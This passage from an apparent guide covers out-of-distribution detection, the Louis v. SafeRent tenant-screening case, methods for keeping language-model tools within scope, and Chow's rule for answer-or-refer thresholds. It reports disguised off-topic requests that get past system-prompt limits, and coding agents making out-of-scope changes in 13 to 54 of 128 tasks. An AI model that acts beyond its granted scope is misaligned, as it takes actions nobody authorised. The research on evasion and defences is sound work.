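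For images, developers usually calculate the distance using features, which are the numbers in the layer just before the model's output, rather than pixels. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the usual version, which calculates the distance to each class average and keeps the smallest. This catches inputs that look very different from the training images, but *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it often misses unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble them.

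*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) tests detection of "far" and "near" unfamiliar cases, using five collections from the MedMNIST set of medical images and a COVID-19 collection. Far cases are a different kind of image from the training data. Near cases, which often matter most in medicine, are the same kind of image but show a condition that the researchers left out of training, such as an unfamiliar disease on a chest X-ray. The researchers shrank every image to 128 by 128 pixels, which could remove the small details that distinguish one disease from another. A hospital should therefore repeat such a test on full-size images before relying on the result.

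### The critique by Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues at New York University and Capital One argue that these scores have a flaw that better formulas cannot fix. Highest class probability and energy measure how uncertain the model is about which known class to choose, while Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the model's features are. None of the three establishes whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. Training a model to distinguish cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so the model may label an aeroplane as a cat with high confidence.

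The study tested 14 image models trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It set the cut-off so that each model accepted 95 percent of familiar images. At that cut-off, models using scores based on their outputs also accepted, on average, over 60 percent of unfamiliar images. If 100 of 1,000 requests were unfamiliar, a tool with these error rates would accept more than 60 of them and wrongly refuse 45 familiar ones.

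A model can also be uncertain about familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the model divides its probability between them. The scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. A diagnostic model could have the same problem with a patient who has two conditions.

The results for text are harder to interpret. A language model that judged with 96 percent accuracy whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95 percent of the sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI. This may do little harm, because SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels. The model also accepted more than 92 percent of the pairs from QNLI, which is a more serious failure because QNLI uses a different task, with questions and possible answers.

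To test Mahalanobis distance, researchers trained a small model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the model's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. The researchers also estimated the best AUC any distance formula could achieve by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the largest model they tested, this estimate was more than 5 percentage points below a perfect score when the unfamiliar images closely resembled familiar ones. Limiting the distance to the most informative features improved the AUC by over 10 percentage points on average, but the best features differed for each kind of unfamiliar image, so a developer who doesn't know which kind will arrive can't choose them in advance.

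Several popular remedies also disappointed:

- Ensembles treat disagreement between several models as a warning. The disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar cases still exist.
- Density models estimate how common an input is among familiar data. Suppose familiar values centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, with the same spread. An accurate density model gives −2 and +2 the same score, although +2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar.
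- Outlier exposure trains the model to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection on most of the tests, but cut accuracy by over 10 percent on altered versions of familiar images.
- An extra "anything else" class works when the developer's examples resemble what later arrives. A model that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice, which were closer to one of its familiar classes, porcupines.

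Müller and Hein are more optimistic about improving the scores. Their slightly earlier paper, *Mahalanobis++* (2025), attributes much of the distance's poor performance to features that vary greatly in overall size, which violates the assumption that they follow a normal distribution. Rescaling each image's features to the same length consistently improved detection across 44 models and outperformed other recent methods. Rescaling takes little effort, so developers who already use the distance should try it. This result does not refute Li and colleagues, though, because rescaling cannot supply information that the model never learned.

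The critique is convincing for near-miss cases, but the scores can still catch gross errors, such as a chest X-ray in a retina clinic. The lender's distance test also avoids part of the problem because it uses the original credit features rather than ones a classifier has learned, although irrelevant features can still hide an odd combination. Developers of specialised tools can often predict what will arrive by mistake. If they collect the images that clinics actually misfile, they can train a useful "anything else" class and measure how many such images each test misses.

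Li and colleagues also point out that detecting a difference is not always the right goal. Hospitals would generally prefer a model that works on images from a new scanner to one that only flags them. But nobody knows whether a model works on a new scanner until someone has tested it there, so flagging is a reasonable temporary measure. The developer can remove the flag once the tests support doing so.

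### What input tests cannot detect: Louis v. SafeRent

All these tests check only the inputs, so they can't detect when someone uses a familiar input for a new decision, such as when a landlord rather than a lender orders a credit file. They also can't detect when a relevant fact is missing from the data. If two people have identical inputs but only one has a guaranteed source of rent, the model and the tests treat them alike. *Louis v. SafeRent*, a class action in Massachusetts, raised both problems.

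SafeRent sells a tenant-screening score that runs from 200 to 800. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2022), it combines credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and eviction history to predict how well an applicant will perform as a tenant. Landlords choose the minimum score, and SafeRent reports whether to accept or decline each applicant. Landlords can't change the formula, and SafeRent does not disclose how it weights each factor.

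The score did not account for housing vouchers, which are public rent subsidies for people on low incomes. A local agency pays most of the rent directly to the landlord, and it can raise its share if the tenant loses income. In Massachusetts in 2021, the agencies paid an average of $1,159 a month per household, while tenants paid $423 for rent and utilities. The plaintiffs argued that credit history is therefore of little use in predicting whether a landlord will receive the rent from a voucher holder. They also objected, as the NCLC does, to using credit scores to predict rent payments at all.

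Mary Louis, a Black woman whose voucher covered about 69 percent of her rent, applied for an apartment in the Boston suburb of Malden in 2021. The management company, Metropolitan, turned her down because of her SafeRent Score. A press account in the AI Incident Database gives the minimum score as 443. Louis offered references from landlords and employers, but the company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. Fortune (2024) reports that her son later found her another apartment that cost $200 a month more. A different housing provider rejected the other named plaintiff, Monica Douglas, because of her score, but accepted her after she appealed with the help of a housing group.

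Louis, Douglas and a local non-profit sued SafeRent, and Louis also sued Metropolitan. They claimed that the score discriminated against Black and Hispanic voucher holders, violating the federal Fair Housing Act and state law, and against voucher holders in general, violating state law. They also brought a consumer-protection claim. Their main argument was disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The complaint cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

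SafeRent replied that landlords make the housing decisions, that the complaint contained no figures on who had been refused housing, and that credit history was only one part of the score. Judge Angel Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, allowed the housing claims to proceed and dismissed the consumer-protection claim. At that stage she had to accept the plaintiffs' facts as true. On those facts, she reasoned, SafeRent effectively controlled the decisions, because landlords relied on a score they could neither examine nor change. She also mentioned a Connecticut case about a different screening product from the same company, in which the plaintiffs had failed to prove at trial that the company denied people housing or made it unavailable.

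The Massachusetts case never reached trial, so no court decided whether the score was accurate for voucher holders. The parties settled, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) made the settlement final on 20 November 2024. SafeRent denied wrongdoing. Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, puts the settlement's value at $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for legal fees.

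The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) is most useful to tool designers for its practice changes, which SafeRent must follow for five years. When a landlord uses its model for affordable housing, SafeRent provides the underlying records but no score or recommendation to accept or decline. For its other two models, the landlord must first certify that the applicant does not currently receive a voucher in connection with the rental. Without that certification, SafeRent gives no score.

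The certificate is an eligibility rule under which landlords state whether a tenant uses a voucher. Landlords are likely to know this because they deal with the housing agency when a tenant uses one. The agreement does not require SafeRent to investigate further, so the rule depends on landlords answering truthfully.

Voucher holders could come back into scope under the validation condition. SafeRent may give them a revised score of its own if the National Fair Housing Alliance (a civil rights organisation) or a similar organisation that both sides agree on finds the score valid for them. A screening score from another company also needs validation by an organisation that both sides accept. Evidence that SafeRent's revised score works for tenants in general might not be enough, because the agreement specifically names voucher holders.

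The condition covers tenant-screening scores but exempts ordinary credit scores, so SafeRent can still send a landlord a voucher holder's FICO Score as long as it names the source. The landlord could then reject the applicant based on much the same credit history, using a score that nobody has had to validate for voucher holders.

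## Keeping a language-model tool to its purpose

A scoring model accepts only the inputs its developer chose, but users of a language-model tool can type anything. Someone who uploads a distribution agreement to a contract-review tool with a chat box can ask for the agreement's exclusivity clause, tax advice or a poem. Software can still check the file, but the developer also has to limit what the model does with the request.

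### Why the other abilities remain

Most developers of specialised tools take a general language model and add a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The system prompt does not change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so a model set up to summarise confidentiality clauses is still able to write a recipe. The model processes the instructions and the user's message together as one text. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, in an essay on limiting models to one application, point out that any part of this text can override earlier instructions. AI companies train their models to give the system prompt priority, which makes the models more likely to follow it but does not guarantee that they will.

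Deleting a model's unwanted abilities is rarely practical. A contract-review tool needs arithmetic to work out a notice period and some medical vocabulary to read a hospital's supply agreement. Many products also share one model through an online service, so the developer of one product can't remove anything from it.

Developers therefore try to make the tool decline out-of-scope requests, even those the model could answer. Delcourt and colleagues recommend blocking everything except listed uses, a principle from computer security. A list of forbidden topics would always be incomplete, but the contract reviewer's 41 clause categories are a complete list of what it should do.

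### System prompts in OffTopicEval

The easiest method is to write the limits into the system prompt. In OffTopicEval, Lei and colleagues gave each model a thorough system prompt for each of 21 roles, such as bank helper, medical scheduler and HR assistant. Each prompt described the role, listed allowed and forbidden behaviour, and included rules against manipulation, a standard reply to out-of-scope requests and examples.

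The English test has three sets of questions:

- 50 in-scope questions for each role, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked
- 3,351 exam questions on subjects like physics and law, the same for every role
- a disguised version of every exam question for each role, about 70,000 in total, which another model reworded to resemble the role's normal work without changing what the question asks

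The researchers combine the results into one score. If A is the percentage of in-scope questions that the model accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised exam questions, the score is the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2AR / (A + R)

GPT-5 accepted 99.05 percent of the in-scope questions. It refused 98.38 percent of the plain exam questions and 63.35 percent of the disguised ones, so its average refusal rate, R, is 80.87 percent. Its score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and R, which is 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87), or 89.0. A model that accepts everything would score 0 by this method, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

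| Model | In-scope accepted (%) | Plain off-topic refused (%) | Disguised off-topic refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
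| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

Qwen-3 (235B) made almost no errors on the plain questions but answered 71 percent of the disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nearly all questions of both kinds, so a good model with a careful prompt can keep to its role even when users try to get around it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

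However, a company's best model is a poor guide to how its cheaper ones behave. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older, smaller model from the company that makes Claude Opus, refused only 8 percent of the plain exam questions. A developer who switches to a smaller model to save money therefore has to test the limits again.

The single score also obscures differences that matter to a buyer. Mistral and Qwen-3 are about two points apart, but Mistral wrongly refused far more in-scope questions. Qwen-3 would be the better choice for a tool used only by hospital staff, who have little reason to disguise their requests. Neither score covers good-faith requests that fall just outside the scope. A user who uploads a lease to a contract reviewer may sincerely believe that it is in scope, unlike one who deliberately disguises a physics question.

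Lei and colleagues' results vary too much to support a general rule that step-by-step reasoning makes models easier to mislead. They draw that conclusion because Qwen-3 models averaged 44 with reasoning switched on and 58 without it. But reasoning lowered the 32B model's score from 72 to 34 and raised the 30B model's from 65 to 89, the best score that any open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) achieved with the system prompt alone.

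The accuracy of five models also fell by 12 to 14 percentage points when the researchers disguised exam questions as banking queries. A user who gets an off-topic request past the tool's limits is therefore more likely to receive a wrong answer than one who asks a general chatbot directly.

A model that answers one off-topic request can become more likely to answer others. In the HR role, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53 percent after it had answered a disguised one. Mistral still refused the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93 to 29 percent. Starting a new conversation for each document would limit this effect.

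### Longer prompts and reminders

Adding detail to the system prompt helped most models, up to a point. Lei and colleagues divided their prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. Llama-3.3 refused 18 percent of plain off-topic questions with only the first part, 85 percent with six parts and 71 percent with all eight. The researchers describe the effect on in-scope questions as marginal, but the share Mistral accepted fell from 91 to 72 percent.

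They also tried adding a reminder after each user's message, so that the model reads it last before replying. One version directs the model back to the system prompt. The other instructs it to restate the request in its simplest form before responding, which tends to expose disguised requests.

The reminder about the system prompt raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4 to 85 percent and its score from 54 to 95, while acceptance of in-scope questions fell by only about one point. GPT-5 had less room for improvement and gained about three points with either reminder.

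On other models, the same reminder made the tool refuse many questions it should have answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of in-scope questions fell from 97 to 57 percent, and Gemma-3 (27B)'s fell from 74 to 37 percent. In Hindi, Mistral's fell from 67 to 19 percent. Reminders are easy to add, so they are worth trying, but the developer has to count wrong refusals in every language the tool supports.

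### Requests that are only partly in scope

Many real requests mix permitted and forbidden parts, as when a user asks the contract reviewer for both a liability cap and an indemnity. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 cases from chatbots in use and found that 47.6 percent involved more than one of the organisation's rules. The chatbots made errors about three times as often on these cases.

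The researchers then tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as chatbots for 30 invented companies. In one example, a user with diabetes asks which lunch to choose. The chatbot may describe the products but must not give personal medical advice, so a correct reply describes them without advising the user. For each of 900 such requests, the researchers listed in advance what the reply should include and avoid. Another model then marked the replies against these lists.

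Five of the models were also tested on each rule separately. Their error rates were 2 to 4 percent with one rule at a time, but 16 to 49 percent when a request involved several. GPT-5.5 did best, but it had also written the test requests, which may have given it an advantage. Longer requests were not noticeably harder than shorter ones, which suggests that the difficulty came from combining the rules.

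Most models did worst when they had to obtain something from the user before answering, such as proof of identity. Models also tended either to include forbidden material or to leave out something the user was entitled to, but not both at once. A test that counts only forbidden material would therefore miss many errors.

The researchers also put 30 mixed requests to each of three chatbots that local governments were already using, and judged 44 of the 90 replies incorrect. They chose difficult requests, so the chatbots' error rate on everyday questions is probably lower. But a developer who tests each rule separately will greatly overestimate how well the tool performs. The clause-by-clause check suggested earlier for the contract reviewer would avoid much of the problem if it ran before the model replies.

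More capable models do not necessarily keep to their limits better. *ScopeBench* (2026) found that AI agents with very similar capability scores differed significantly in how well they stayed within scope. Precise instructions can help a great deal. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding agents made out-of-scope changes in 13, 54 and 24 of 128 tasks. They made none after researchers added a scope statement to each request.

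### Clinical tools and emergencies

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) reports the final results of the experiment described earlier, with 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. The researchers instructed the models not to give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, because software that gives them would be regulated as a medical device in the US.

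On questions about preventive care, neither model's final answers broke this limit. In the five emergencies (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose), GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 responses and Llama 3 in 52 percent. A longer prompt with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change these overall rates. Both models gave such advice without a plea from a supposed intern who didn't know what to do, and adding the plea reduced it in three of the four combinations of model and prompt.

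In four of its answers on preventive care, Llama 3 first displayed device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology. A user could have read the advice before it disappeared. A tool that checks its replies should do so before displaying them.

The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate. If they were right, a tool that refuses may withhold useful help from someone who needs it within minutes. A bystander can follow some of GPT-4's suggestions, such as calling emergency services, starting CPR and giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues point out that regulators have no category for software that helps bystanders in this way.

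But Llama 3 made other doubtful recommendations in their table besides aspirin for an opioid overdose. It also suggested aspirin for anaphylaxis, where the urgent treatment is epinephrine, and for stroke, where doctors first need a scan to rule out bleeding. Even if all 25 of GPT-4's responses were correct, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 11 percent, by the formula used earlier for the 102 test contracts. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 25 responses cover only five scenarios.

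Other evidence is mixed. Freyer and colleagues tested a popular health app whose "AI Doctor" used GPT-4. In one of three test cases, a user reported chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight. The app suggested jet lag and recommended light exercise, although the symptoms could mean a blood clot in the lung. The review *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease* describes a test in which first-aid advice for heart attacks from Bing Chat, an older chatbot, followed guidelines only 7 to 17 percent of the time, depending on the country. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, however, clinicians judged ChatGPT's advice on emergency visits medically appropriate. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that public chatbots may omit essential details of resuscitation guidelines.

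Weissman and colleagues' finding therefore weakens the argument that a tool should refuse because its emergency advice would usually be bad. It doesn't show how often a particular tool is wrong, and in an emergency a doctor has little time to catch an error. The lack of time is also why the FDA guidance used in the experiment treats software for such decisions as a device. (The agency updated its guidance in 2026, according to *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on liability for misdiagnosis, so developers should check the current text.)

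A complete refusal is still hard to defend when someone may be dying. The developer could add a few first steps, such as calling emergency services, to the tool's scope and have clinicians check them against guidelines. The tool would then give those steps in fixed wording, without generating any others.

### A classifier ahead of the model

A classifier can read each request first and pass on to the main model only those it judges to be in scope. The classifier may be a small separate model that sees only the text, or a probe, which uses the main model's activations (the numbers the model calculates while reading). *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), an IBM study, describes a probe built by averaging a model's activations at each layer and training a small network to sort the averages into "accept" and "reject".

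If the classifier stops a request, a user can't talk the main model into answering it. The developer can also retrain the classifier without changing the model. Delcourt and colleagues tested simple probes on two small Llama 3.2 models that were supposed to answer only science and technology questions. The best probes distinguished these questions from those on other subjects with over 90 percent accuracy, while system prompts were largely ineffective.

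Classifiers can accept out-of-scope requests or refuse in-scope ones, and the balance between these errors depends on the classifier's cut-off. In one of the IBM experiments, the probe wrongly refused 19 percent of in-scope requests. In a conversation, a message such as "And the second one?" doesn't state its topic, so the classifier has to read the earlier messages too, and these can make an off-topic request look in-scope. In one test, the IBM probe did worse when an in-scope exchange came before the out-of-scope request.

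Probes also require access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an online service usually don't provide. Developers who use such services need a separate classifier.

### Fine-tuning, preference training and Circuit Breakers

A developer who can change the model's weights has more options. Yunis and colleagues compared a system prompt and a probe with three kinds of training, and also tried two of these one after the other.

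Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, which pair in-scope requests with a correct answer and out-of-scope requests with "I cannot answer that."

Preference training gives the model a better and a worse reply to each request. The better reply is an answer if the request is in scope and a refusal if it is not. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on these pairs without a separate model to score the replies.

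Circuit Breakers, a method that other researchers developed to stop models from producing dangerous content, changes the activations themselves. Let h be the original model's activations for a request and h′ those of the model in training. For in-scope requests, training keeps the two close together by minimising

‖h − h′‖²

For out-of-scope requests, it minimises

max(0, cos(h, h′))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations are (3, 4), changing them to (6, 8) gives a cosine of 1, while changing them to (−4, 3) gives 0. Pushing the activations to a right angle disrupts the model's processing, so it can no longer produce a proper answer. It often repeats the same fragment instead, which the researchers counted as a refusal. A commercial tool would have to detect this broken text and replace it with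 a readable message.

The researchers tested versions of Mistral, Granite and Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards. In one experiment, they limited Mistral to six kinds of language task, such as summarising and judging the sentiment of a review. The refusal examples in its training covered only mathematics and programming. They then tested the model on those subjects and on two new kinds of request, general questions and everyday tasks such as writing a recipe.

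| Method | In-scope refused (%) | Maths and programming refused (%) | New kinds refused (%) | Quality of in-scope answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10 | 70 | 42 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 | 0.46 |
| DPO | 1 | 100 | 54 | 0.21 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 | not measured |
| Circuit Breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7 | 100 | 54 | 0.46 |

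Fine-tuning gave good in-scope answers and almost no wrong refusals. But it caught only 28 percent of the new kinds of request, fewer than the system prompt alone did. The model had apparently learned to refuse mathematics and programming rather than everything outside its job.

More varied training examples largely solved this problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers added more kinds of refused task while keeping the total number of examples the same. Fine-tuned models became much better at refusing new kinds of request, and Circuit Breakers did better only when the examples had little variety. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples, so a developer with a small budget should collect many kinds of out-of-scope request before many of each kind.

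The training examples of requests to refuse should include some that are close to the tool's purpose. When the researchers tried to limit a model to summarising news, the trained methods generally worked well if the refusals in training included other kinds of summary. For the contract reviewer, this means training it to refuse leases and employment contracts as well as requests for recipes and poems.

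Yunis and colleagues write that applying fine-tuning and Circuit Breakers one after the other often gives the benefits of both. In the table, the combination kept the quality of fine-tuning but refused fewer new kinds of request than Circuit Breakers alone. When they limited the model to mathematics and programming instead, the combination wrongly refused 26 percent of in-scope requests, compared with none for fine-tuning and 16 percent for Circuit Breakers. Small differences in training length also sharply changed the results of Circuit Breakers. The researchers therefore recommend fine-tuning and probes in most cases.

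None of the methods came close to stopping every deliberate attempt to evade the limits, although probes and Circuit Breakers did better than the others. The study's conclusion that system prompts are insufficient is less convincing today, because Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well with a prompt alone. Its advice to use varied training examples is more likely to still hold, because any model can learn too narrow a rule from narrow examples.

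### Answering only from supplied documents

Many tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They search a collection of documents for relevant passages, add these to the user's question and tell the model to answer only from the passages. The developer can update the documents without retraining the model, and users can check the answer against its source.

The method fails most easily when a question is on topic but the documents don't contain the answer. Suppose a supply agreement requires the seller to insure the goods but gives no amount. If the user asks how much cover the seller must buy, the search will find the insurance clause, but the model may supply a typical figure from its training.

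*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate such questions in bulk. A language model lists the facts in a news article. The researchers hide some of them and ask the model to guess what is missing. They keep the guesses that the article doesn't support and have the model turn them into questions. From 2,000 articles they produced more than 10,000 unanswerable questions. People checked a sample of 216 answerable and unanswerable questions and found that 95 percent had the correct label.

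Similarity search offers little protection against these questions. The best of five search methods ranked the original article first for 56 percent of them and in the top ten for 85 percent. A document can therefore closely match a question without containing the answer.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt only asked for an answer based on the article, GPT-3.5 recognised 14 percent of the unanswerable questions and Llama 3.3 (70B) recognised 71 percent. Adding two worked examples raised these figures to 62 and 82 percent. Llama 3.3 reached 92 percent with a third prompt, which asked the model to reason step by step and to state explicitly when a question could not be answered. Peng and colleagues attribute the larger models' gains to their reasoning ability and knowledge, but the instruction to flag unanswerable questions may alone explain much of the improvement,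 and any developer can add it.

This part of the study used only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100 percent. A developer who copies the test should mix in questions the documents answer.

The researchers also trained probes to recognise unanswerable questions. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was about as accurate as asking a 70-billion-parameter model directly. The small model's activations evidently contained information about whether the answer was in the article, even though the model often failed to use it when asked.

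More recent work suggests that specialised tools still have trouble recognising out-of-scope requests. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), researchers gave a drug-discovery agent ten such requests, such as designing a metal-organic framework. The agent seldom recognised that the type of molecule was outside its scope.

Citations do not solve the problem either. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* warns that a model may cite a real source that doesn't support its claim, and a clinician will notice only by reading the source. Software can catch invented quotations by checking that a quoted insurance clause appears in the contract, but someone still has to read the clause to see that it contains no amount.

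### Combining the methods

Developers can combine several of these methods, but the benefit depends on whether the methods fail on the same requests. Suppose a classifier misses 10 percent of out-of-scope requests and the model, on its own, would answer 20 percent of them. If the two fail independently, 2 percent will get through. But some requests, such as a lease that looks like a supply agreement, may get past both. If the model answers 80 percent of the requests the classifier misses, 8 percent will get through.

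Wrong refusals also add up. If the classifier declines 5 percent of in-scope requests and the model declines 3 percent of the rest, users lose about 8 percent of the answers they should have received. The developer therefore has to test the complete tool as well as its parts.

Restricting the output is often more reliable than adding another filter. The contract reviewer's software could accept from the model only a category from the fixed list and a passage copied word for word from the contract. The model might still highlight the wrong passage, but the tool could not display an essay on tax or an opinion on whether a court would enforce the clause.

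## Setting the threshold between answering and declining

Any detection score or classifier needs a cut-off at which the tool declines a request or refers it to a person. The developer should set it according to how much harm errors and wrong refusals would cause.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for this choice in 1957 and returned to it in 1970. Suppose a user asks the contract reviewer whether an agreement contains an exclusivity clause. A wrong answer costs the law firm £5,000 on average, a referral to a lawyer costs £200, and a right answer costs nothing. If p is the chance that the tool's answer is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a referral, then answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. The tool should answer only if this is no more than the cost of a referral:

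(1 − p)E ≤ R

p ≥ 1 − R/E

If a wrong answer costs £5,000 and a referral costs £200, the tool should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 200/5,000, or 96 percent. An answer with a 98 percent chance of being right has an expected cost of £100, so the tool should give it. At 90 percent the expected cost is £500, so the tool should refer the request instead.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of a referral vary from case to case, which is realistic. If a colleague can check the clause for £50, the threshold rises to 0.99. If the user has to hire an outside specialist for £1,000, it falls to 0.80. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the tool doesn't need an exact probability. With a threshold of 0.8, it should answer whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

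The two kinds of wrong answer often have different costs. Suppose that missing a clause costs £5,000, wrongly highlighting a passage costs £250 of a lawyer's time, and referring the request costs £200. Comparing expected costs then gives two cut-offs. The tool should report "no clause found" only if the chance of a clause is below 4 percent (200/5,000), highlight the passage if the chance is above 20 percent (1 − 200/250), and refer anything in between.

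These costs change, so the deployer must be able to change the threshold. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on the economics of limiting AI systems, calls a system "mis-built" if nobody can adjust its threshold. If a law firm moves from routine supply contracts to company takeovers, an error might cost £50,000, which would raise the threshold from 0.96 to 0.996.

### Error rate and coverage

Raising the threshold reduces errors among the tool's answers but also reduces coverage, the share of requests it answers. Suppose the contract reviewer receives 1,000 in-scope questions. Its chance of being right is 99 percent on 600 of them, 97 percent on 200, 92 percent on 100 and 70 percent on the last 100.

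| Bar | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate among answers | Cost of errors and referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 | 5.0% | £250,000 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 20 | 2.2% | £120,000 |
| 0.96 | 80% | 12 | 1.5% | £100,000 |
| 0.98 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | £110,000 |

Referring the hardest 100 questions prevents 30 errors. Referring the next 100 prevents 8, and the 200 after that only 6. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes these diminishing returns and recounts Chow's finding that the slope of the trade-off curve equals the rejection threshold. Here, a referral is worthwhile if it prevents at least 0.04 errors on average (200/5,000). Each referral in the second group prevents 0.08 errors on average and each in the third only 0.03, so the developer should stop after the second group.

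A seller can advertise a 1 percent error rate by having the tool answer only the easier questions. Buyers should therefore ask for the error rate and the coverage (the share of questions the tool answers) at the same cut-off.

### Why the rule fails outside the scope

Chow's rule suits requests that are in scope but hard, such as a question about a badly drafted exclusivity clause. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But for in-scope requests, the developer can use test questions to correct the tool's probabilities. If the tool got 93 percent of the questions right where its estimated chance of being right was 97 percent, the developer can lower that estimate to 93 percent.

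Nobody has made this comparison for out-of-scope requests. Suppose the tool assigns a 98 percent chance of being right to its answers about employment contracts under German law, but only 60 percent of them are right. It would answer, because 98 percent is above the threshold. The expected cost of answering would be 40 percent of £5,000, or £2,000, which is ten times the cost of a referral. Raising the threshold may not help, since a model can also assign 99.9 percent to answers that are right far less often.

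The tool therefore needs a scope check that doesn't rely on the model's confidence in its answer. *Removable Defects* reaches the same conclusion, citing a 2016 proof by Cortes and colleagues that a cut-off on a restricted model's own confidence is not the best rule for when it should refuse. The scope check should come first, and Chow's rule should apply only to requests that pass it.

The paper also argues that recognising an out-of-scope task takes much less work than solving it. Its argument uses a statistical result under which the evidence needed for detection grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the miss rate. Cutting the miss rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would then take about as much extra evidence as cutting it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. This is persuasive if the detector can keep gathering useful evidence about a request, but a request just outside the validated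 scope may offer very little.

### How many refusals are wrong

Even a good scope check can produce many wrong refusals if out-of-scope requests are rare. Suppose a tool receives 10,000 requests, of which 400 are out of scope. If the check refuses 90 percent of the out-of-scope requests and 3 percent of the in-scope ones, it makes 360 correct refusals and 288 wrong ones, so 44 percent of its refusals are wrong.

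The table below changes only the share of requests that are out of scope:

| Out of scope | Caught | Missed | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are wrong | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 300 | 97% | over 100% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 297 | 77% | 17% |
| 4% | 360 | 40 | 288 | 44% | 7% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 270 | 23% | 5% |

The last column uses the earlier costs of £5,000 per error and £200 per referral. It shows what share of the caught requests would have to end in an error, if the tool answered them, for the savings from the check to cover the cost of its referrals. It assumes the tool would have answered the wrongly refused requests correctly.

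At 4 percent, the check is worth using even if only one in 14 of the caught requests would have caused such an error. It can therefore be worth using despite a high share of wrong refusals, although users who are wrongly refused may disagree. At 0.1 percent, the check isn't worth using at these costs. It would have to be more accurate or prevent a much more serious harm.

Developers often test with a much higher share of out-of-scope requests than users send. On a test set that is half out of scope, only 3 percent of this check's refusals would be wrong. The deployer should estimate the real share of out-of-scope requests from a sample of those it receives before deciding what refusal rate to expect.

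### Conformal calibration

The developer may not know how harmful each kind of error is well enough to base the threshold on it, but may still want to limit wrong refusals to, say, 3 percent. Conformal calibration sets a cut-off that does this, using only in-scope examples. It works with any score for which a higher value means a less familiar request.

The developer scores 999 in-scope examples that played no part in building the score, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The position of the cut-off is

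(999 + 1) × (1 − 0.03) = 970

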